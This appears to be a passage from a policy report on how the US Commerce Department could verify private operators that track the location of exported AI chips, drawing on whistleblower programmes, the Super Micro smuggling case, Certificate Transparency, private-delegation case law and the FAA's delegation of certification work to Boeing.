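The June text treats a breach of its requirements as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, so if the final rule included a duty to report, BIS could fine a company for a late or missing report. The maximum fine might be much lower for an independent operator than for an exporter. Fines can reach twice the value of the transaction, but an operator that only runs servers hasn't sold any chips. If BIS had to use the fixed limit instead, it could fine the operator at most about $375,000 per violation at 2025 rates, which may be less than the operator would lose if a large client left.

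BIS also needs to keep the penalty for reporting late well below the penalty for hiding a case. If they were the same, an operator that missed the deadline by a week would have little reason to report at all. BIS could charge a modest fine for each day of delay and reserve the largest fines and loss of accreditation for operators that hid cases.

Proving what a company knew may be a bigger problem than the size of the fine. Grunewald (2025) wrote in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* that BIS was reportedly reluctant to impose even civil penalties without evidence that a company knew of a violation. An operator's record of a dismissed alert could supply that evidence, so the operator has a reason not to keep one.

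The rules for banks are a poor model for recording dismissed alerts. Banks must keep copies of the reports they file for five years, but FinCEN confirmed in October 2025 that they need not document a decision not to file. This saves work on millions of harmless alerts. A chip operator would have far fewer alerts, and the dismissed ones could not be sampled without records. BIS could require a short entry for each dismissed alert, with the readings, the owner's explanation, the reason for dismissal and the name of the person who decided. It could also set a penalty for a missing entry, even if nobody had diverted the chip.

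### Paying whistleblowers

An employee who sees a manager suppress an alert could tell BIS, but would risk losing their job. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would give the employee 10% to 30% of any resulting penalty, along with confidentiality and protection from retaliation. The bill is modelled on a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. By mid-2025 the SEC had paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion. In one case, three insiders at the brokerage Merrill Lynch shared $83 million after the firm settled for $415 million.

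Grunewald argues that the same approach would suit chip exports, because employees of exporters, server makers, distributors and data centres are often well placed to see violations. His main example is the chipmaker TSMC, which reportedly made parts for more than a million of Huawei's AI accelerators. The violation became known only after an outside research firm examined a Huawei chip. The penalty could exceed $1 billion, so an insider who had reported the violation when TSMC had made half the chips might have received over $150 million.

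The award for exposing a suppressed alert would be 10% to 30% of the penalty, so it would depend on which violation the tip proved. If an exporter had knowingly shipped $300 million worth of chips to a smuggler, the maximum penalty would be $600 million, and the award on that amount would be between $60 million and $180 million. If an operator had only failed to file one report, the penalty would be $375,000 and the award at most about $112,000, which is little compensation for a whistleblower whose career ends as a result.

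The programme would also be weak against the shell companies that do much of the smuggling. BIS has difficulty collecting penalties from a small reseller in Malaysia with no American assets, and without a penalty there is no award. Grunewald acknowledges this, but notes that many companies involved in chip exports have substantial American business. BIS could usually collect penalties from an exporter or an accredited operator.

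Large rewards might encourage false reports, or lead employees to save up evidence instead of warning their employer. The SEC requires whistleblowers to swear that their information is true, bans people who file frivolous claims and rewards those who raise the problem internally first. People who staged a violation to collect the reward would usually lose money, since they would owe the full penalty and get back less than a third of it.

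Penalties would fund the whistleblower programme, including the staff to review tips. BIS has collected a median of $13 million a year in penalties since 1996, which Grunewald thinks is enough to start with. He warns that slow decisions have weakened other whistleblower programmes. BIS is already behind on its inspections, which suggests that it would need those staff before it invited many tips.

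The whistleblower bill is not among the three chip measures that Eastland named in the defence package. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Under this bill, a whistleblower would still depend on BIS to pursue the case, which is a drawback if an administration prefers not to hear about diversion. Grunewald mentions the alternative of letting individuals sue violators and keep part of the penalty, as they already can for fraud against the government. These lawsuits would not need BIS to act first, but their legal future is uncertain because a federal judge in Florida ruled them unconstitutional in 2024 and the case went to appeal.

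## How to check the operator

BIS can punish an operator for hiding a diversion only if it learns of the diversion, and for that it needs information the operator doesn't control. It could send inspectors to randomly chosen sites, plant chips whose true location only BIS knows, have several operators measure the same chips, or make the operator keep a log that it can't secretly rewrite. No government has used any of these checks on an AI chip tracker, so the evidence for them comes from a smuggling prosecution, an experiment with ordinary internet machines and the companies that vouch for websites.

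### Random visits

An inspector who doesn't work for the operator visits a random sample of sites and compares what is there with the operator's records, much as engineering colleges rechecked Gujarat's pollution auditors. If a fraction f of the site records are false and the inspector visits n sites, then:

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the records are false, 59 visits give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 1% are false, it takes 299 visits. Dividing 3 by the fraction of false records gives roughly the number of visits needed.

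The total number of sites has little effect on how many visits are needed, unless it is small. An operator with 20,000 sites needs no more visits than one with 2,000. If there are only 200 sites and ten are falsely recorded, 51 visits are enough instead of 59.

The formula gives a site with 50 chips the same weight as one with 10,000. BIS could make a site's chance of selection proportional to the number of chips there. The fraction f would then be the share of chips at falsely recorded sites, which is closer to what BIS wants to know.

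If 59 visits find no false records, BIS can be about 95% confident that less than 5% of the records are false. But 5% of a million chips is 50,000, so tens of thousands of chips could still be missing. If three of the 59 records turn out to be false, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. BIS would then have enough evidence to open an investigation, but it couldn't tell how many chips are missing.

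BIS should take a copy of the records before it chooses the sites, so that the operator can't correct an entry when it hears that an inspector is coming. BIS should also keep random visits separate from visits to suspicious sites. Inspectors will probably find more violations per visit at suspicious sites, but they will learn little there about the accuracy of the other records.

A false record doesn't prove that the operator lied, since the chip's owner may have deceived it. The original timings can help show which happened. If they indicate that a chip was outside Malaysia and the operator still recorded it as inside, the operator is at fault. If the timings look normal, the owner may have used a decoy, or the operator may have invented them.

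IAPS's estimate implies $3,000 per visit, so 59 visits would cost about $180,000 and 299 would cost about $900,000. If visits cost ten times as much, the totals would be $1.8 million and $9 million. Staffing may be a tighter limit than money, because 299 visits is about a fifth of the end-use checks BIS now makes each year for all goods.

### What the Super Micro case suggests about visits

The formula assumes that visiting a falsely recorded site always exposes the false record, but American prosecutors have described a scheme designed to prevent this.

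According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the defendants used this company to send servers to China, including $510 million worth in a few weeks in the spring of 2025. When the manufacturer audited the buyer that August, the defendants allegedly filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. They allegedly reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection.

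The department did not name the manufacturer, but Super Micro has acknowledged that the case involves two of its employees and a contractor. The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* attributes the details of the inspection to the indictment, which also accuses Sun of lying to a Commerce officer during the inspection. Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Fortune (2026) reported that his trial would begin in March 2027. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reported that the third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, had not appeared in court by October. The allegations about the inspections therefore remain unproven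 against Liaw and Chang.

The Justice Department describes the replicas as an attempt to pass the Commerce inspection but does not say whether it succeeded. The allegations still show how a visit might fail. If a visit to a falsely recorded site has only a chance d of exposing the problem, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ, and the number of visits needed for a 95% chance of detection rises quickly as d falls.

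| Chance that a visit exposes a false record | Visits needed if 5% of records are false | Visits needed if 1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 299 |
| 90% | 66 | 332 |
| 50% | 119 | 598 |
| 20% | 299 | 1,497 |
| 0% | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Improving the visits is therefore usually better than making more of them. Suppose an inspector who counts boxes and reads labels has a 20% chance of noticing replicas, while one who makes randomly chosen servers sign a challenge has a 90% chance. If 5% of the records are false, BIS needs 299 visits of the first kind but only 66 of the second. Even if the second kind cost twice as much per visit, BIS would spend less than half as much in total.

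The alleged replicas were in warehouses, where servers sit in boxes without power. An inspector there would have to choose some boxes, unpack the servers and switch them on, which takes longer than a test in a working data centre. BIS could save money by using video instead, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that video is easier to stage than a physical visit and that a smuggler might use AI to generate the footage. An inspector could also ask for surveillance recordings from the days before a visit, which may be more useful. According to the Justice Department, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker preparing the replicas.

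The table also assumes that each visit is a separate chance to catch the problem. If one smuggling ring runs all the false sites and has found a way to fool inspectors, the visits may all fail for the same reason. Using different inspectors and changing the tests would reduce this risk.

The smugglers may also have help from inside the company that does the checking. As Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, they put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to remove the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make the buyer's data centres seem large enough for all the servers. If that is true, more audits by the same company would have helped little. BIS should choose the inspectors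 for its own checks, and confirm a lease with the landlord rather than rely on the tenant's copy.

Visits are also the best check on copied keys, because inspectors could use the hardware test that Tee and Happel propose. The test takes a few extra seconds, which doesn't matter during a visit. BIS would need a reference reading of each chip taken before export, and the method has only worked in small trials so far.

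### Test chips

BIS could also buy some chips through ordinary channels, register them at one place and run them somewhere else. If the operator reports them as correctly located, BIS knows that something is wrong.

For example, BIS might register a server in Kuala Lumpur but install it in Taipei, about 3,200 km from the nearest landmark in Singapore. Its replies would take at least 32 ms, whereas a server in Kuala Lumpur should reply in a few milliseconds. The operator should notice this, ask the registered owner for an explanation and, if the explanation is poor, report the server to BIS. BIS could deliberately give a poor explanation to see whether the operator reports the server.

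BIS could vary the test by switching a server off to see how long the operator takes to report it, or by moving a server after several months of normal readings. BIS should also include some correctly registered chips with slow connections, since an operator that reports every slow reply would pass the other tests.

The American government has run similar tests at its borders. In December 2005, investigators from the Government Accountability Office drove cars containing small amounts of radioactive material into the United States from Canada and Mexico. The radiation monitors detected the material at both crossings, but customs officers let the cars through after seeing forged documents that they had no way to verify. A test of the monitors alone would have missed this failure. Test chips can show how an operator responds to an alarm, as well as whether its landmarks are accurate.

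By the same formula, if an operator wrongly clears one displaced chip in five, 14 independent tests give a 95% chance of catching at least one error. If it wrongly clears one in 20, the same chance requires 59 tests. Eight chips in one server share a network connection, so they count as one test. BIS would do better to spread its servers over many sites than to fill one rack.

At $35,000 each, the chips for 14 eight-chip servers would cost about $3.9 million, not counting the other hardware and the space. BIS could move and reuse the servers, or rent some of them. It might also borrow some from government laboratories, as long as the operator couldn't recognise the chips from their serial numbers.

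The main weakness of test chips registered to an unknown small company is that they would reveal carelessness but not favouritism. An operator that protects only its best clients will treat such a company honestly. To test for favouritism, BIS would need to hide chips in a large client's fleet, which means telling someone there. BIS could tell only one or two people and change clients each time, but a client that profits from leniency may warn the operator.

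The test also stops working if the operator learns which chips belong to BIS. To avoid detection, those chips need ordinary owners, ordinary workloads and a believable purchase history. As few BIS staff as possible should know about them, especially if BIS officials often go on to work for operators. The exporter and the chip designer don't need to know either, because each chip already has a genuine key.

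### Landmarks from several operators

An operator can't hide a suspicious reading as easily if other companies are timing the same chips. Sheng and colleagues designed their system, BFT-PoLoc, for a network in which nobody fully trusts the landmarks, the computers that do the timing. It gives a reliable limit on a machine's location even when some landmarks report false timings, as long as not too many do.

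The system uses each landmark's timing to set a limit on how far the machine could be, in each direction, from its claimed location. If all the landmarks were honest, the smallest limit in each direction would be the best one to use. But a dishonest landmark can report a very short delay, which makes its limit far too small. The system therefore discards as many of the smallest limits in each direction as there might be dishonest landmarks, and uses the next smallest.

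Suppose that ten landmarks time a chip registered in Johor and that BIS wants the system to tolerate false reports from three of them. If all ten reported correctly, the limits in the direction of China would be 400, 450, 500 and 600 km, with six larger ones. The system discards the three smallest and places the chip at most 600 km from Johor in that direction. If the three landmarks with the smallest limits falsely report 0 km, the system discards those zeros and still gets 600 km. But if a fourth landmark also falsely reports 0 km, its zero becomes the answer, and a chip in China can appear to be in Johor.

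Discarding readings makes the answer safer but less precise. In the example, the honest landmarks could have shown that the chip was within 400 km. The guarantee also depends on the calibration, because even an honest landmark gives a wrong limit if its curve converts a delay into too short a distance.

Sheng and colleagues tested their tracking system while working for a company that builds such systems. They used machines in and near the United States, and their results depended heavily on the number of landmarks.

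| Landmarks | Honest machines confirmed to within 100 km | To within 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | About 20% | About 80% |
| 37 | About 25% | About 85% |
| 450 | About 45% | About 95% |

In another test, 206 machines in Canada, Mexico, Cuba and Puerto Rico falsely reported that they were in the mainland United States. The system caught all of them by rejecting every machine that it could not place within 1,000 km of its reported location. With 450 landmarks, that rule also rejected 5% of the machines that reported their true location. Relaxing the limit to 1,500 km reduced this to 2%, but the system then caught only 90% of the false reports.

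Those results are for honest landmarks. The stated tolerance for dishonest ones is 2%, or nine out of 450, with a 12% error rate in classifying machines. Sheng and colleagues think the system could perhaps tolerate 10% if it ignored a 60-degree sector around the least certain direction, but a chip tracker might not want to do that if the sector pointed towards China. The paper's abstract also mentions accuracy above 95% under attack, but that figure is for a simulation of the calibration step, not the final location estimates.

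The tolerance is too low for the situation BIS would most likely face. If four companies each ran a quarter of the landmarks, one dishonest company would control 25% of them. BIS could set the system to tolerate that share of false landmarks, but it would then discard at least a quarter of the limits in every direction. Sheng and colleagues did not measure how precise the real system would be at that setting.

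With only a few operators, it would be simpler to have each one estimate every chip's location separately and investigate when they disagree. One honest operator would be enough to expose a false clearance. A corrupt operator would report that a chip is close to its registered address, so the estimate closest to that address is not necessarily right. BIS could settle a disagreement by timing the chip's responses to a BIS server or by sending an inspector.

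The companies would need landmarks in the same regions for this to work. If one company covered Southeast Asia and another covered Europe, neither could check the other. BIS could still give each region to one main operator, but it would need a second company to run a smaller network there. The two should also use different hosts. If both rent their servers from the same cloud company, anyone who controls that company's machines could alter both sets of readings.

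At IAPS's later estimate of $25,000 a year per landmark, adding ten independent landmarks in a high-risk region would cost $250,000 a year. Investigating disagreements would cost extra, and there might be many at first, because two honestly run networks can easily produce different results for a chip with a poor connection.

Adding landmarks doesn't protect against a chip designer that misuses its control of the keys. Sheng and colleagues assume that nobody can forge a signature. If Nvidia gave a decoy a copy of a diverted chip's key, every landmark would measure the distance to the decoy correctly, and all the operators would agree on the wrong location. Nothing suggests that Nvidia has done this, but BIS couldn't use the landmarks to rule it out.

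### A log that the operator cannot rewrite

If police find a chip in Shenzhen that the operator had recorded in Malaysia, the operator might add a backdated alert to make it look as if it had flagged the chip six months earlier. A tamper-evident log would expose the change. Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites' identities, already use such logs, partly because hackers issued fraudulent certificates through a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, in 2011.

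DigiNotar was a certificate authority. It issued certificates confirming that a cryptographic key belonged to a particular website, much as a chip designer vouches for the key in each chip. Browsers trusted these certificates, and the Dutch government used them for many of its services. DigiNotar had passed its outside audits.

An intruder broke into DigiNotar's network in June 2011 and in July began issuing false certificates, including one for Google's websites. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July and cancelled the false certificates it found, but missed the Google one. It did not warn browser makers or the public. Somebody then used the Google certificate to intercept Google users' traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all of them in Iran.

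The fraud became public in late August, about six weeks after DigiNotar had discovered the break-in, when an Iranian user asked about a browser warning on a Google forum. Google had built a list of its own genuine keys into Chrome, so Chrome detected the false certificate. Other browsers had no such list and would have accepted it.

The security firm Fox-IT later identified at least 531 false certificates. It couldn't be sure of the full number because DigiNotar had kept its logs on servers the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with them. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, the Dutch government took over running its systems, and the company went bankrupt in September. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands for a week at the government's request, to give Dutch organisations time to replace their certificates. A government that depended on one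 chip-tracking operator might also hesitate to remove it at once.

Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, which was published as a technical standard in 2013. A certificate authority submits each new certificate to logs that anyone can search. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate, normally within a day. Since 2018 Chrome has required such promises for new certificates from the authorities it trusts, so an authority can't keep a certificate secret and still expect it to work in Chrome.

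Even before that, in September 2015, Google used the logs to find a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. A company owned by Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it. Google announced this four days after the certificate appeared. Symantec blamed internal testing and at first reported 23 improper test certificates, but Google soon found more in the logs. Symantec then counted another 164 for real domains and 2,458 for unregistered domains. Symantec had passed its audits. Browser makers later stopped trusting its certificates, after outsiders found further problems.

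These logs rely on a calculation called a hash, which turns any record into a short string of characters, or digest. Changing the record changes its digest. The log combines the digests in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single top digest covers the whole log. Anyone who saved yesterday's top digest can check that today's log contains all of yesterday's records, unchanged and in the same order. Proving that a log of a million records contains a particular record takes only about 20 digests.

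The operator could log every change to its registry and key list, every set of timings and every decision to dismiss an alert. It would send the log's top digest to BIS and several other parties each day. The recipients would need to compare digests, because a dishonest operator might otherwise keep two logs and show BIS only one.

The records shouldn't be public, since they would reveal where valuable chips are and who bought them. The operator could publish only the top digest and show each owner the records for its own chips. It should add a long random number to each record before calculating the record's digest. Otherwise, a rival with a list of serial numbers and data centres could calculate the digests of likely combinations until one matched.

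Storing the log would be cheap. If each monthly reading took a kilobyte, a million chips would produce about 12 gigabytes a year, which fits on a phone. The larger cost would be paying people to search the log for mistakes.

False chip records are less likely to be reported than false website certificates. Google knew which certificates it had requested and had a strong reason to look for others, but a smuggler won't report a false record of his own chips, because it protects him. BIS would therefore have to rely on people with less at stake, such as a landlord who sees that a tenant has registered 5,000 chips in an empty hall.

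BIS could also compare the log with other information. Ten thousand H100s can draw about 7 megawatts before cooling, so a record that puts them in a building with a 2-megawatt supply must be wrong. Sales records would show chips that nobody had registered. The log alone can't reveal either problem, because a false address looks like a real one and an unregistered chip has no entry.

A log is most useful for the key list. If an employee swapped a diverted chip's key for a decoy's, the log would show a second key for the same chip. A chip should rarely need a new key, so BIS could require an explanation for every replacement. The log wouldn't reveal a copied key, though, because the public half would stay the same.

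### Which checks to buy

BIS can't rely on any one of these checks, because an operator could mislead it in several ways.

| What the operator or designer might do | Visits that test working chips | Test chips | Landmarks from other operators | Shared log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear distant chips through poor calibration | Likely to reveal it, but slowly | Reveal it | Reveal it, unless they share the error | Only keeps the evidence |
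| Falsify readings for a favoured client | May reveal it | Miss it, unless that client hosts one | Reveal it | Only keeps the evidence |
| Dismiss genuine alerts | May reveal it | Reveal it if the habit is general | Reveal it if the others report honestly | Shows who dismissed them, and why |
| Rewrite records after a scandal | Miss it | Miss it | May contradict the new version | Reveals it |
| Leave chips off the registry | Reveal it only if the chips are on site | Miss it | Miss it | Reveals it only in comparison with sales records |
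| Copy a chip's key for a decoy | Reveal it only with a hardware test | Miss it | Miss it | Misses it |

The shared log is probably the best place to start, because it is cheap and makes the other checks more reliable. With it, inspectors can compare a site with records that the operator can no longer change, and BIS can see how the operator handled a test chip. Independent landmarks in high-risk regions would come next, because they are the only check in the table that covers favoured clients all the time.

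For a network of a million chips, BIS might make 66 thorough visits a year at $30,000 each, spread $3.9 million worth of test chips over four years, and pay for ten independent landmarks. That comes to about $3.2 million a year, or a little over $3 per chip, not counting the BIS staff needed to decide which failures were honest mistakes and act on the others. Many of BIS's own inspections have stalled at that stage.

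## What the government has to keep

American law lets BIS hand most of the measuring and inspecting to private firms, but limits their power to decide what happens to other companies. Courts developed this limit in cases about coal prices, telephone subsidies and horse racing. It protects companies from unaccountable private power, but does much less to ensure that the government still understands the work it has handed over. A lack of such understanding was a large part of what went wrong when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) left most of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing.

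### From coal to telephones

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of the industry. The Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the producers' interests often conflicted with those of the companies they would govern. Congress then wrote a new law under which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices. A government agency could reject or change the proposals, and none could take effect without its approval. The Court upheld that law in 1940.

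The most recent ruling is the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telephone and internet carriers to subsidise service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private non-profit company manages the money. Each quarter it adds up the carriers' revenue forecasts, estimates what the subsidies will cost and sends both figures to the FCC, which uses them to set the charge. A group called Consumers' Research argued that the company was in effect setting a tax.

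Six of the nine justices disagreed. The FCC appoints the company's board and approves its budget. The company may not make policy and must ask the FCC what an unclear rule means. Anyone who objects to one of its decisions can have the FCC review it from scratch. Above all, the company's forecasts have no effect until the FCC has reviewed them and set the charge.

Consumers' Research also complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the forecasts. The Court replied that it doesn't matter how often an agency overrules its private helper, as long as the helper's recommendations need the agency's approval. BIS could therefore accept all of an operator's recommendations for years without breaking this rule. According to Venable's *Enduring Delegations* (2025), Justice Jackson went further, doubting that the Constitution contains a separate rule against private delegation at all.

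### The horseracing cases

The fund's administrator only gives advice. Courts disagree about whether a private body may also enforce the law. The main dispute concerns the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private corporation that Congress empowered in 2020 to write and enforce national rules for thoroughbred racing under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, found the rule-writing arrangement unconstitutional because the FTC could check only whether a proposed rule was consistent with the law. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC told them that it had no power to question the Authority's view. Congress responded by letting the FTC cancel, add to or change the rules, and every appeals court that has considered the amended arrangement has accepted it.

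Enforcement is still in dispute. Judge Duncan (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that the Authority could investigate, issue subpoenas, search stables, impose fines and sue without asking the FTC. By June 2026 the Authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings. In one case, private investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance in a vet's trailer. They fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months, although the Authority conceded that he had bought the substance before the ban and forgotten about it.

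The FTC can reconsider a penalty afterwards, but the penalty normally applies in the meantime, and many people settle before the FTC sees the case. The Fifth Circuit concluded that review at that stage came too late. Duncan compared the arrangement to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the mayor reviewing the fines. He reasoned that everybody would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the law.

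The Sixth Circuit upheld the same powers. It reasoned that the FTC could control enforcement through its power over the rules, for example by requiring the Authority to get approval before suing. The Fifth Circuit replied that an agency can't use a rule to change how Congress divided powers in the statute.

According to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), the Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold, so the Authority can continue its work for now in most places. In May, Oklahoma and other states asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision, according to the docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). The Authority filed its response at the end of August.

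Taken together, the cases support letting a private firm gather facts and recommend decisions if a government agency can approve, reject or change its work before that work binds anyone. If the agency can step in only afterwards, courts in one part of the country may uphold the arrangement while courts in another strike it down. BIS would be unwise to build a national system on the more permissive reading while the Supreme Court may still reject it.

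### Three kinds of operator

If the server in Johor suddenly became slow to reply, an operator that only measures would tell BIS how far away the server could now be, and BIS would decide what to do. This is close to what the telephone fund's administrator does, and it should survive a legal challenge in any court. The operator has more discretion than someone adding up revenue forecasts, because it chooses which readings to trust, but its report doesn't change anyone's legal position.

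A second kind of operator would judge whether the server's owner had complied with the export licence. This is still acceptable if the finding is a recommendation and BIS makes the decision. It becomes risky if the finding automatically stops the owner's next delivery and the owner can only appeal to BIS afterwards, because the Fifth Circuit would probably treat that as private enforcement.

BIS should sign every decision that causes a company to lose a licence, a licence exception or a shipment. Findings should not take effect automatically if BIS fails to object within 14 days, because a bureau with a backlog of overdue inspections would often let the deadline pass without reading the file. The FCC's rules do treat each quarter's charge as approved after 14 days, but the Supreme Court accepted this because the FCC has already reviewed the forecasts and set the charge before the 14 days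 begin.

Under the IAPS plan for export auditors, an auditor could take away an importer's licence exception by withholding its approval, if the importer can use the exception only while it has a clean audit. BIS could avoid this by treating a bad audit as evidence and deciding for itself whether to withdraw the exception.

The third kind of operator would set the standard, for example by deciding how much delay counts as suspicious or which landmarks count as trusted. If a committee of chip designers could bind every exporter, including the designers' smaller rivals, its power would closely resemble that of the coal producers in 1936. The committee could still draft the standard if BIS had real power to change it. BIS should also adopt a specific dated version, because a rule requiring compliance with the committee's standard "as amended" would let the committee change everyone's obligations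 later without BIS's approval.

Huizenga's June text of the Chip Security Act gives no private operator any power to punish. BIS could therefore write its own controls into the regulations or the contract, as the FCC did, and wouldn't face the Fifth Circuit's objection about rewriting a statute.

The Fifth Circuit's opinion also suggests which controls to include. It compares the FTC's weak position with that of the SEC, which oversees FINRA, a private regulator of stockbrokers. The SEC can investigate and sue on its own, take over enforcement of FINRA's rules, remove FINRA's directors for cause and withdraw its recognition of FINRA. The FTC has none of these powers over the Authority. BIS would have a power similar to withdrawing recognition if it could withdraw an operator's accreditation.

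The constitutional cases arise when somebody complains that a private body has treated them too harshly. An exporter won't sue an operator for clearing a customer that was smuggling chips. Courts are therefore unlikely to correct an operator that is too lenient, which BIS has more reason to fear than one that is too harsh.

### Work that only officials may do

A separate set of rules applies when the government buys services. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one so closely related to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. The definition normally excludes gathering information for officials and giving them advice.

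A 2011 policy letter from the White House budget office sets out how agencies should decide which work must stay with officials. Some work belongs to officials by its nature, such as conducting criminal investigations and controlling prosecutions. For other work, the answer depends on how much discretion the contractor has. A contractor may choose among options if existing rules limit the choice and an official regularly oversees it or gives final approval. The contractor may not commit the government to a course of action when those rules leave the choice open.

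Federal contracting regulations have long applied the same distinction to inspections. A contractor may provide inspection services if the agency watches the work closely, but only an official may approve a federal licence or inspection. For chips, a private inspector could count servers and test their signatures, while a BIS official would accept or reject the result.

The 2011 letter also covers "critical functions", which an agency needs in order to control its mission. Contractors may perform them, but the agency must keep enough employees with the skill to manage that work. Chip tracking would almost certainly be a critical function if BIS relied on it to enforce export controls.

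These rules apply to work that the government buys, so they don't directly cover an operator that an exporter hires, even if BIS relies on the operator's reports. If exporters fund the system, BIS might therefore not be required to keep skilled staff, although it would need them just as much.

### How the FAA delegated work to Boeing

For most of its history, the FAA has relied on private experts to help certify aircraft. The law lets it delegate testing, inspection and the issuing of certificates. It can withdraw a delegation at any time, and anyone affected by a delegate's decision can ask the FAA to reconsider. On paper, the FAA therefore has much of the control that courts look for.

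Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers, who dealt directly with FAA staff. In 2009 it moved Boeing to Organization Designation Authorization, under which Boeing chose and managed the employees who acted for the FAA, and the FAA supervised their unit. By the time of the 737 MAX, the unit had about 1,500 members. The FAA office that oversaw it had about 45 employees, or one for every 33 members.

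The FAA's reason for delegating was much the same as BIS's. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate hearing that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the delegated work itself. The manufacturers' engineers also knew the designs better than anyone in government.

The FAA tended to delegate a larger share of the work as a project went on. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show that each part of the aircraft met the rules.

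The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

### What the investigations found

Investigators for the House Transportation Committee obtained a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did delegated work for the FAA. In it, 39% said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These employees judged Boeing's designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid them and decided their promotions.

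The investigators also described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot judged that the result would have been catastrophic. The investigators found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA, although some of the delegated employees knew about the test.

The FAA's knowledge of MCAS was patchy. In 2016 Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at one time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and extended the system to low speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not. The FAA did not do its own detailed analysis of MCAS until after the first crash.

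An international panel of aviation regulators similarly found in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. This finding matters for BIS because an agency can't sensibly decide which work to keep if it relies on the operator to tell it which work is important.

Delegation was only partly to blame. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who set training requirements, although a jury acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. That kind of deception could have happened without delegation. The FAA also made bad decisions when it had good information. Its managers accepted Boeing's view on the protection of the MAX's rudder cables over the objections of the agency's own specialists. A committee that the Transportation Secretary appointed concluded in 2020 that delegation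 was sound overall and that the FAA should improve it rather than abandon it.

### The 2020 law and its results

Congress kept the system but changed it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each member of a manufacturer's unit and assign its own specialists to advise the members. A manager who interferes with a member's work can face a civil penalty. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond.

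The law also required an expert panel to review the manufacturers, and the panel reported in February 2024. Boeing had reorganised its unit to give its members more protection from the managers whose work they judged. The panel considered this an improvement, but found that Boeing could still retaliate through salaries and through the ranking of employees for layoffs. A rule against interference is hard to enforce in such cases because the retaliation can look like an ordinary decision about pay.

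The FAA also struggled to supervise Boeing's factories. In October 2024, nine months after a panel blew out of a new MAX in flight, the inspector general reported that the FAA's methods for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems were not effective. This failure involved manufacturing rather than certification, but it suggests that the 2020 law alone had not made the FAA a strong supervisor.

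The FAA took back some of the work it had delegated to Boeing. From 2019, its own inspectors issued the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. It could do this only because it still had people who knew how to inspect an aircraft. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks.

BIS could do a small share of each delegated job itself. It might run a few landmarks, carry out one inspection in ten and regularly recalculate some locations from the original timings. Its staff would then know what a normal reading looks like and could take over for a while if an operator failed. The small team that IAPS has in mind for its auditor programme would have little time for this work.

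A BIS engineer can repeat a ping or test a chip's signature in a few minutes, whereas checking how a flight-control system behaves in every situation takes months. Staying competent should therefore cost BIS less than it cost the FAA, provided BIS starts before all its best engineers have left to work for the operators.

### An operator that can stop chips

So far the operator has only been able to report. According to Infobae, Representative Foster wants to go further with a bill he plans to introduce next year, which would require each advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. The June text of the Chip Security Act, by contrast, does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch.

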